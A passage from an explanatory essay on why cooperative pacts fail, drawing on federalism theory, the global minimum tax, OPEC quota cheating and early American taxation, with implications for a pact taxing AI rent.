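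A pact can also fail because one member is too strong. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) ask what keeps a national government from overwhelming its members and what keeps the members from free-riding. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* explains why it is hard to prevent both at once. A center strong enough to punish free-riders can also exploit the members, who then have less reason to stay.

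No central government runs the minimum tax, but the United States acted somewhat like one when it won an exemption for its own companies. A pact to tax AI rent would need American support or enough members to withstand American pressure.

Oil exporters had trouble keeping to their agreements even when they faced no stronger member. In the early 1980s, members of the oil cartel OPEC agreed to limit production, but several sold more than their share. Saudi Arabia kept prices up by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 3.4 million in 1985. It then stopped offsetting the others' extra sales, and in 1986 the price collapsed.

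The American states had a similar problem after independence. Congress could ask them for money but couldn't tax anyone, and the states paid well under half of what it requested. The Constitution of 1787 gave Congress its own power to tax. Minimal states whose pact failed in this way could also give a common government the power to tax, but they would then be parts of one strong state.
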